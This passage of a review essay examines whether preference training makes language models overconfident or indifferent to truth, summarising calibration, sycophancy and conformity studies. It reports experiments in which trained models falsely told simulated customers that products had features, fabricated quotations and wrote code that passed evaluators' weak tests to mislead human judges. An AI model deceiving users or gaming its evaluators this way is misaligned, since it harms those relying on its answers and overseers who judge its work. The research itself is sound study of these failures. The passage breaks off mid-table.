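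To find out why, Leng and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They attached a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in confidence score, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the answer was the worse of its original pair. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse one a high score, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without confidence scores.

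Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. One retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair, so that it learns to favor high confidence on the answer judges chose and low confidence on the one they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score r during training, using the model's stated confidence s on a scale from 0 to 1:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of rewards) × (s − 0.5)

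If the running average is 2, an answer that scores 3 receives a reward of 3.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 2.2 when it states 10%. An answer that scores 1 receives 0.2 and 1.8, respectively. Stating high confidence therefore increases the reward only for answers that score above average.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Question set | Accuracy before → after ordinary RLHF | ECE before RLHF | ECE after ordinary RLHF | ECE with retrained reward model | ECE with adjusted reward |
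|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 12.2% → 11.0% | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| Science (SciQ) | 87.3% → 91.1% | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense | 71.8% → 76.4% | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.1% → 46.5% | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Counting objects | 48.3% → 49.1% | 50.5 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0% → 50.5% | 43.1 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

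After ordinary RLHF, this model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell on four of the six datasets, although Leng and colleagues write that RLHF worsened calibration. Mistral 7B's ECE rose on five of the six, by less than two points each time.

If a model is overconfident in every band, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the Llama model's average stated confidence still rose after RLHF on all six sets, by between 0.2 and 1.8 points, but accuracy rose by more on four of them. Its average confidence was already above 87% on every set before RLHF.

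Both corrections reduced ECE on all six sets and left the models about as good at general conversation. They did less to make confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the common-sense questions, the adjusted reward cut ECE from 17.3 to 4.6 points, but AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.584. The model had mostly learned to express less confidence in all its answers, right or wrong.

Both corrections use the judges' preference, or the reward model's prediction of it, as a stand-in for correctness, and add no new information about which answers are true. Where judges approve of a false claim, these corrections would train the model to state it with high confidence and to express doubt about the true answer that the judges rejected.

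### How judges treat a hedge

Preference data shows a bias similar to the one in reward models. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for phrases that express doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and phrases that stress certainty. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases stressing certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%), so the judges seem to have disliked doubt without preferring emphatic certainty.

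A plain statement may sound certain without any emphasis. In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants saw only the opening of an AI system's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

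Raters may have had good reason to mark down hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chatbots to express their certainty, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%. A rater who couldn't check the facts would have been right more often by choosing the emphatic answer.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed this complication by adding a hedge to an answer and changing nothing else. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, but all five reward models they tested scored the direct version higher. The models' accuracy at picking the correct answer also dropped by an average of 22.6% when that answer contained a hedge.

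AI judges have a similar bias. In an experiment from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a Llama 3 judge favored GPT-4o over the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added phrases to GPT-4o's answers signaling how certain it was, the share fell to 22.8%.

Fein and colleagues largely corrected the problem without retraining. They compared a reward model's activations on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, took the average difference, and removed that component from the activations before the model computed its score. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. This suggests the reward models had some usable information about their own reliability, which their general bias against hedging had hidden.

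### Which stage does the damage

Even if the reward is biased, preference training may not cause most of the overconfidence in finished chatbots. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attributed the problem mainly to instruction tuning, an earlier stage. Working with the original LLaMA 7B, they measured calibration on predicting ordinary text, completing facts from Wikipedia and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning made calibration worse, especially when another AI system had written the training examples, and RLHF then left it roughly unchanged.

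Later work suggests the opposite. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 through every stage of its training. They asked it 22,267 trivia questions and counted the answers with an average token probability of at least 95%.

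| Stage just completed | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (base model) | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

The last column, worked out from the other two, is the most useful. A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of answers it gives with 95% confidence or more. The base model met that standard, and every later stage took the model further from it. Much of the growth in confident errors came with a growth in confident correct answers, but errors grew faster. (The exact numbers deserve some caution, because the paper reports both 38 and 63 confident errors for the same base model.)

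Part of the increase in confident errors comes from chat formatting. Huang and colleagues gave three other chatbots the same prompts as their base models, without the usual chat formatting. This eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral 7B, two-thirds for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. They conclude that changes inside the models explain most of the increase, but their counts don't clearly support that.

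*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) provides the most controlled comparison of methods. It trained copies of one small Qwen3 chatbot on identical data using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or DPO. The supervised version reached an ECE of only 3.4 points, while the other two methods sharpened the model's confidence. Because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, the result shows that later supervised training can repair calibration. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. It also suggests that the harm Zhu and colleagues saw came from their particular instruction data and settings, not from instruction tuning in general.

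Contrary to the overall pattern, Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, reports a lower ECE on school mathematics for the chatbot version of Llama 3.2 3B (28 points) than for the base version (65 points). This result covers one small model on one task, and it again compares a base model with a finished chatbot, so it is weak evidence about RLHF in particular.

Preference training probably adds to overconfidence in many models, but other training stages contribute too. The overconfidence also looks correctable. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a base model's confidence to correct a chatbot's. Using confidence from Gemma 3 12B, the method reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 points.

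### Overconfidence without a judge

Verifiable rewards offer a useful comparison because they don't depend on a judge's preferences. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with such a reward. On problems from a 2024 competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, which would normally reduce ECE, so they also used a version of ECE that counts only bands where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points.

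Rewarding a model only for correct answers pushes it toward certainty. Suppose that on a certain type of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another is right 40% of the time. A model that gives each answer in those proportions is perfectly calibrated and scores 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), but a model that always gives the first answer scores 60%. Training therefore moves the model's probability for the first answer toward 100%, though that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

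Ma and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that once a model is overconfident, the changes that most improve its accuracy conflict with those that improve its calibration. They therefore train the two separately. The model first reasons and answers, then states its confidence. They reward the reasoning for being correct and the confidence statement for matching the model's success rate, which they estimate partly from several attempts at the same problem. If six of eight attempts succeed, the model should state a confidence close to 75%. Each reward affects only its own part of the text. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average ECE fell from 43.5 to 12.8 points, with accuracy as high as under the ordinary method. Earlier attempts to combine both goals in one reward, for instance by adding a proper scoring rule, had lowered accuracy somewhat.

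*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, a model's confidence in a finished chain of reasoning was a good guide to which chains to trust. Even an overconfident model can be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, so its confidence can still be useful.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that standard training and evaluation also reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. If benchmarks deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only above 75% confidence. Developers who choose between versions of a model by benchmark score will tend to select the one that guesses, whatever raters prefer.

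There is little public evidence on the calibration of the most capable models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence since GPT-4 therefore comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

### Splitting calibration by approval

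Even conclusive evidence that preference training causes overconfidence would not show that it makes models track social acceptability. An overconfident model is too sure of its answers in general, whereas a model that tracks acceptability is too sure of claims its audience approves of and not sure enough of claims its audience dislikes. Most of the questions in these studies couldn't distinguish the two, because hardly anyone has a stake in the answer to a school arithmetic problem or an obscure trivia question.

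None of the studies described here separates its questions by how socially acceptable the answers are. Huang and colleagues come closest, sorting some of their questions by how many people visit the relevant Wikipedia page. Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure topics. But page visits don't measure whether people approve of a particular claim about a topic.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that chatbots are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies the same answer. This bias is unrelated to evidence, but simple deference to the user would have the opposite effect, making chatbots more confident in the user's answer.

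A direct test would use claims whose truth is known from something other than opinion, such as a later event or a physical measurement. Researchers would use a survey to find out which claims the raters, the public or scientific bodies approve of. Just before and just after preference training, they would ask the model how likely each claim is to be true, then compare its confidence with its accuracy separately for approved and disapproved claims.

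Suppose they pick 100 approved and 100 disapproved claims to which the model gave 70% before training, and 70 in each group are true. Preference training could then have either of these effects:

| | Share true | Confidence before | After, if generally overconfident | After, if tracking acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved claims | 70% | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Disapproved claims | 70% | 70% | 85% | 55% |
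| ECE, all claims | – | 0 points | 15 points | 15 points |

The two models have the same ECE but differ in the gap between the two groups, which is zero for the overconfident model and 30 points for the one that tracks acceptability.

The approved and disapproved claims need to start at the same confidence because overconfidence pushes probabilities toward the extremes. A claim at 80% might rise to 95%, and one at 20% might fall to 5%. A model is more likely to already believe the approved claims, so comparing all approved claims with all disapproved ones could make ordinary overconfidence look like deference to the judges. As a further check, researchers could train another copy of the model on verifiable rewards alone. If confidence rose in both copies but the gap between approved and disapproved claims appeared only in the one trained on preferences, the judges' approval would be the likely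 cause of the gap.

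## Models that assert more than they believe

A model can give an overconfident answer because its internal estimate is too high, or because the answer doesn't reflect the estimate, which is still sound. Telling these apart requires measuring both the estimate and the answer, before and after preference training. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated shop.

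### The shop assistant

In the simulation, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products, such as televisions. The chatbot's prompt lists eight features of each product, while the customer sees at most the prices. The customer requires one feature, such as 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the required feature, lacked it, or had it listed as "not specified". They varied the cheapest product because the customer would most want that one to have the feature.

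In one scenario, the customer needs a microwave with a quick-start button. The prompt lists the button for two of the three microwaves but leaves it unspecified for the cheapest. Before the shop training, Llama 3 8B recommended one of those two and noted that the information on the cheapest one was unclear. Afterwards it claimed that all three had the button, and it recommended the cheapest.

The reward for this training came from another AI model. Both chatbots in the experiment came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama 3.1 70B played the customer. Llama read conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the shop whose service it judged more satisfactory. It was not given the feature lists, so it usually couldn't tell true claims from false ones. The researchers checked its choices by showing each of ten comparisons to 30 people,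 and the majority agreed with Llama every time.

To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the chatbot a separate multiple-choice question about whether the product had the feature, with "1" for yes and "2" for no. They took the probability of the first token in its answer as its belief. Another language model classified the chatbot's claim to the customer as positive, negative or uncertain.

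### The Bullshit Index

Like DeVilling, Liang and colleagues start from Frankfurt's account of bullshit. They measure indifference to truth by how weakly a model's yes-or-no claims correlate with its beliefs:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (mean belief when claiming yes − mean belief when claiming no) / σ × √(q × (1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and q is the share of claims that are "yes". Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% to four products having a feature. The table shows the index for four patterns of claims.

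| Pattern | 90% | 80% | 20% | 10% | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | yes | yes | no | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lying | no | no | yes | yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Indifferent | yes | no | no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Eager | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A systematic liar gets a low score because its claims still depend on what it believes. The eager model is harder to interpret. It claims "yes" only for the three products it thinks likeliest to have the feature, so its claims still follow its beliefs, but it needs much less confidence to give good news. Its index is 0.34 higher than the honest model's. A rise in the index could therefore reflect greater eagerness instead of indifference. (For a model that always claimed "yes", the index would be undefined.)

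### What changed

The table shows how often each chatbot claimed that the cheapest product had the required feature.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3 8B, before → after | Llama 2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

The increase for absent features is stronger evidence than the increase for unspecified ones, because claims about absent features contradict information in the prompt. A positive claim about an unspecified feature is a bluff, like DeVilling's invented delivery date.

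The claims still depended on the facts, but less than before. Llama 3 8B was 30 percentage points more likely to make a positive claim when the feature was present than when it was absent, down from 76 points before training. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, somewhat less than the difference between the honest and eager models in the example.

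Liang and colleagues conclude that the model becomes "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. They compared how often the model made a positive claim at each level of belief, before and after training. Positive claims were much more common after training, especially where belief was low. If training had only raised the model's beliefs, positive claims at any given level of belief would have stayed about as common, so the way the model reported its beliefs must have changed. This comparison can't rule out that the beliefs also changed somewhat. Showing that they didn't would require comparing average belief before and after training, separately for present, absent and unspecified features.

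### Is the first token a belief?

An advantage of the experiment is that the model should easily know the right answer, because the feature list is in its prompt. But this means "belief" here is little more than the ability to read a list, and there is no obvious reason the shop training would damage that ability. A model's views on nutrition or economics depend on what it learned in pretraining, and preference training might affect them differently.

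Training could have changed the model's answers to the belief question as well as its claims. If the model had learned to say yes to everything, its measured beliefs would have moved toward its claims, and the experiment would have understated the gap between them. Alternatively, the model may have learned to exaggerate only in conversations with customers. A numbered quiz question looks nothing like those conversations, so a correct answer might show only that the exaggeration hadn't spread to quizzes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. The yes-or-no format also gives the model no way to report that a feature is unspecified. Probes offer another way to estimate belief.

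### What caused the false claims

The evidence that the reward caused the false claims is stronger, because the *RLHS* paper includes a control. In a second version of the training, the AI customer chose a product and learned whether it met the requirement before judging the two shops. The customer still expressed a preference, but could now hold a false claim against the chatbot that made it.

In the paper, a customer scores −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. When Llama 2 7B was trained with reinforcement learning, customers averaged −0.71 if the judge had rated the conversation alone and +0.18 if the judge had learned the outcome before rating. Preference training therefore produced much worse advice when the judge couldn't detect false claims.

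Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people.

| | Judge saw only the conversation | Judge also learned the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediately after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so training on those ratings would have done almost nothing to favor the more honest one.

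### From a shop to respectable opinion

The shop experiment is an extreme case. Its chatbots had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 10,000 comparisons of one kind, all made by a judge who couldn't check the claims. The rise from 20.9% to 84.5% multiplies the odds of a positive claim by about 21. In the idealized mathematics of amplification, with an optimization strength of 2, a judge would have to pick the positive claim about 82% of the time to produce that increase. The biases in ordinary preference data are much smaller.

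The effects outside the shop were also much smaller. Liang and colleagues tested the trained Llama 3 8B for sycophancy, meaning how much its answers shift with the user's preferences, and its score rose only from 0.685 to 0.700. Its accuracy at spotting made-up answers to questions fell from 57% to 50%. In *Machine Bullshit*, an AI judge looked for four kinds of misleading language. In the shop, unverified claims rose by 55.6 percentage points and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) by 57.8 points. On political questions, both rose by only about 4 points, while vague "weasel words" rose by about 10. These labels are rough, since people who labeled similar answers barely agreed with one another.

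More importantly for the acceptability hypothesis, the experiment varied the evidence but not what the customer wanted to hear, which was always that the cheapest product had the required feature. A chatbot that had learned to please the customer would give that answer, but so would one that had only learned to confirm features. A test with a customer who needed a television *without* internet features would distinguish the two, because the first chatbot would say the television lacked them and the second would say it had them.

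Pleasing a customer is also a much narrower goal than being respectable. Nobody loses social standing for believing that a vacuum cleaner lacks a particular filter, and no institution has a position on it. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding customer satisfaction can lead a model to make claims that don't match the information it has, but it doesn't show that ordinary raters similarly push models toward mainstream opinion.

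Nor do the index scores for finished chatbots. Liang and colleagues report 0.952 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, close to the maximum. Those tests used only scenarios in which the prompt stated a drawback, such as an investment fund's high risk, and measured whether the chatbot disclosed it. If a chatbot believes in the drawback every time, its belief hardly varies, and a correlation with something that hardly varies reveals little. (The correlations printed beside these scores also appear to be ten times too large.)

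Results from training on ordinary human preferences are less dramatic. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on the crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, but most of the drop came in the supervised stage, when the models imitated the answers that crowdworkers had preferred, before reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization. The crowdworkers' tastes may therefore have contributed, but training on comparisons accounted for less of the drop.

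### Convincing human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether people can catch the errors of a model trained this way on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the argument and the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

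For the passages, Wen and colleagues ran the training once with a reward model built from general Chatbot Arena preferences and once with one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, the model received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had usually relied on two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
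|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, specialized reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the specialized reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They put no less effort into judging the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

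After training, the model defended its wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One argument about academic publishing included made-up quotations full of economic statistics. Its incorrect programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' tests. One program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

### The bugs and the reply

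In their re-examination, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut every passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Most of the shortened passages no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

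Wen and colleagues had checked their code by training a model directly on whether its answers were correct, and its accuracy improved. But that check didn't use the reward models, so it couldn't have shown that they lacked the passage.

In their corrected run, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave the full passage to both the chatbot and the general reward model, and had the newer Llama model argue before choosing an answer. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing.

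The missing text may not explain the whole original result. When the passages were cut again, with the newer model and the other changes kept, correctness was much lower than with full passages but did not fall as the reward rose. The original pattern may therefore also have depended on the older model or on having it answer before reasoning.

They did not repeat the human evaluations, the run with the specialized reward model or the programming experiment. The code for the programming experiment also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in that experiment.

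In a reply published with the critique, the original team argued that cutting long texts is common in popular training software and that companies with less computing power may do the same. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the specialized reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They stand by the study as a "model organism", an example of a problem created for study, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended deception.

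The point about limited time has some merit, since many real raters judge answers they can't check. But the evaluators in the study had three minutes with the passage, so a reward model that wasn't given it was a poor imitation of them. The paper had also presented its training as standard practice, not as a model organism.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original. Real people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers, so training against a poor judge can produce errors that are harder to catch. The programming result may largely hold, but its reward came from two automatic tests, not from anyone's preference. The passage experiments are weak evidence on whether models misreport what they know, because the model usually lacked the text it needed to know the answer. They accidentally reproduced the shop's "not specified" condition, in which the model has no information,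 the judge can't check its answer, and bluffing is rewarded.

In both the shop study and the corrected passage experiment, models were more accurate when the judge had better information. The judges had rewarded false claims because they couldn't tell the claims were false. Neither study tested a judge who could see that a claim was well supported and disliked it anyway.

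## Who endorses a claim, and who will read the answer

A more direct test of acceptability tracking keeps the question fixed and adds a sentence endorsing a particular answer. Researchers then vary either who the endorsement comes from or who will read the reply. Changing the readers should change the answers of a model that tailors them to its audience. A model that treats the endorsement as evidence should respond to its source, but only as much as the source's reliability justifies.

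### Changing the source

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, did both with four frontier models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. (Shapira also led the mathematical work on how RLHF amplifies sycophancy.) They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked most plausible.

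In the first experiment, the claim came from the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer. The models followed the user more often than a friend or stranger, but they followed credible sources far more often than the user. The tool's answer was especially influential, and it moved most models nearly as much when the user only reported it.

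A professor is more reliable than a typical user but also more respectable, so this result fits both explanations. The second experiment separates them better because it attributed the claim to an anonymous "independent source" and changed only the source's stated accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose, as evidence tracking predicts.

In a third experiment, the user and another source backed different wrong options in the same prompt. When the models changed their answer, they chose the more trustworthy source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This suggests that a tendency to please the user was not the main influence on their answers.

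Following a reliable source into an error can be reasonable. If a question has ten options, a model might give 80% probability to its own answer and 5% to option B before a source says the answer is B. If the source is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options when it errs, the probability of B should rise to 81% if the source is right 90% of the time, 32% if it is right half the time, and 11% if it is right 20% of the time. However, real mistakes cluster on tempting options, and the experiment used the most tempting one. If the most reliable source chose B in half of its mistakes, the model should end up almost evenly divided between B and its original answer. The experiments therefore show that models respond to reliability in the right direction, but not that the size of the response is right.

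### Rank and reputation

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models questions in algebra, law and medicine, each with a one-line note endorsing an answer from someone at one of four levels of expertise. The table shows how a small DeepSeek reasoning model responded when the endorsed medical answer was wrong. Without any endorsement, the model got 54.3% of the questions right. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the options, so a fall in entropy means the model became more certain.

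| Endorser of the wrong answer | Change in accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 points | +0.13 |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 points | +0.11 |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 points | +0.11 |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 points | −0.26 |

Mammen and colleagues conclude that high-ranking endorsers make models more confident in the resulting errors. In this example, only the physician made the model more confident, and the entropy figure covers all the model's answers, not just its mistakes. A correct endorsement from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points, about as much as an incorrect one lowered it.

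One exception to the pattern is Qwen2.5 14B, which became more accurate on the algebra questions after wrong endorsements at every rank, though the gain shrank from 18.5 points with a high-school student to 11.4 with a professor. Mammen and colleagues read each answer directly from the model's token probabilities, without letting it reason first, so their finding that reasoning models are just as susceptible is less informative than it sounds.

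Models don't simply defer to whoever has more prestige. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) attributed obscure New Age statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found such statements more credible when they came from the scientist. Six language models mostly preferred the spiritual leader, but when Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, most of them preferred the scientist. If the models were just reproducing the public's respect for scientists, they should have preferred the scientist both times.

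Another of Guan's experiments comes closer to separating respectability from evidence. One fictional villager correctly predicted the river level in 18 of 20 weeks, and another in 10. The models gave more credence to the better forecaster's claims about other natural events, such as the cause of a fever. But when the better forecaster, with the same record, credited the predictions to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, this advantage shrank by about 5 to 18 points in every model.

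The lower trust in a forecaster who credits a river spirit could reflect acceptability tracking, since belief in spirits is less respectable than measurement. But a forecaster's method is also evidence about how well their success will carry over to fevers. When the forecaster claimed only an intuitive sense of the river, trust fell in two models at least as much as it did for the spirit. For those models, the lack of a checkable method may explain the drop. In GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, trust fell less for intuition than for the spirit, which makes an effect of respectability more plausible.

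### Hiding the answer from the user

Changing the source of a claim can't show whether a model also adjusts its answer to please the reader, so Shapira, Cheng and Orgad kept the user's false claim and changed who would see the reply. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the model that the score depended solely on factual correctness.

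The user's claim shifted the models toward the wrong answer by about the same amount in both conditions. To check that the models hadn't ignored the instructions, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer. They also added a second task in which one choice earned points only if the user received the reply, while the other always earned a fixed number. The models understood the instructions and used them when points depended on who received the reply.

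Shapira, Cheng and Orgad infer that factual sycophancy is mostly excessive updating. Models usefully revise their answers based on what they read, but give a user's unsupported statement more weight than it deserves. Approval-seeking doesn't easily explain why models follow textbooks more readily than users, or why they still follow a user who will never see the answer.

This argument concerns what drives the model when it answers, and bears much less on how the tendency arose. Suppose judges often rewarded agreement during preference training. Training would strengthen whatever internal process produced the agreeing answers, which could simply be one that gives extra weight to any claim in the prompt. Checking first whether the user could see the reply would not increase the reward, because ordinary training conversations always have a user waiting for a reply. The same process would therefore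 also operate when a private grader reads the answer.

The comparison also removed any reward for approval from both conditions, so they differed only in whether the user could see the answer. A stronger test would add a condition in which the user's rating determined the score. The result also can't rule out deference to respected institutions, because a private grader of factual questions is itself an audience that expects the accepted answer.

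### When there is no right answer

Audience effects do appear in some other settings. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) put models in an imaginary meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. They told the model that it privately preferred one fruit and that several colleagues preferred the other, then described the ballot as secret in some prompts and named in others.

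Four of the six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, switched to their colleagues' choice more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot alone but conformed much more when also told that the vote would count in its performance review. Because the colleagues' opinions were the same in each comparison, Bito et al. attribute the difference to social pressure.

The audience had a real effect here with the evidence held fixed, but no factual question was at stake. The models may have been playing the role of a sensible employee, who might also let colleagues have the banana. In the private-grader experiment, by contrast, the models were asked for a correct answer and told that nothing else would count.

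*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested models on cases where private and public information balanced exactly, so a rational agent should have had no preference between them. Models favored the public information only in the most uncertain of the three tasks, a legal one. This might be conformity, but the experiment didn't vary who would see the answers.

### Flattering self-reports

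Questionnaires are another way to study approval, because people tend to describe themselves more favorably when they think someone is assessing them. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues found a similar tendency in GPT-4 and its contemporaries in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024). They used a 100-item personality test and varied how many items the model saw at once, starting a new conversation for each batch. Seeing more items made it easier for the model to recognize the test.

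As the batch grew from one questionnaire item to twenty, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, while its scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose. The average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations, a very large effect. Between batches of one and ten, the shift was nearly as large for Llama 3 (0.98 standard deviations) but small for Llama 2 (0.18).

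Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect, even with a single item, as showing it five items at once. The shift therefore probably doesn't come only from longer batches encouraging the model to be consistent with its earlier answers. When Salecha and colleagues reversed the wording so that the flattering response was often to disagree, the shift fell by about half but didn't disappear, so the model wasn't only agreeing with whatever the items stated.

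More recent studies have not repeated this test, but they have found socially desirable answers in newer models. Okada and Furukawa (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, asked nine models to portray invented personalities. On ordinary rating scales, all of them shifted their answers in a flattering direction. The bias was much smaller when the models had to choose between two equally flattering statements.

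In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) asked Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4.1 mini to simulate American survey respondents. The models gave the socially approved answer more often than real respondents had. Rephrasing the questions in neutral, third-person terms brought two of the three models closer to the human answers. But on every question with a socially approved answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so political slant could explain part of the gap.

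The personality results show that signs of being assessed can change how a model describes itself. They don't show that its answers about the world change too, because a chatbot's level of neuroticism isn't a fact it could look up and misreport. The results also come only from finished assistants, so they don't establish what role preference training plays.

### Resisting users can mean resisting correction

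If factual sycophancy is excessive updating, making a model resist users might also make it resist good evidence. To test this, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad filled half of their question set with questions that the models had initially got wrong, each paired with a suggestion of the right answer.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a trusted source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
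| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

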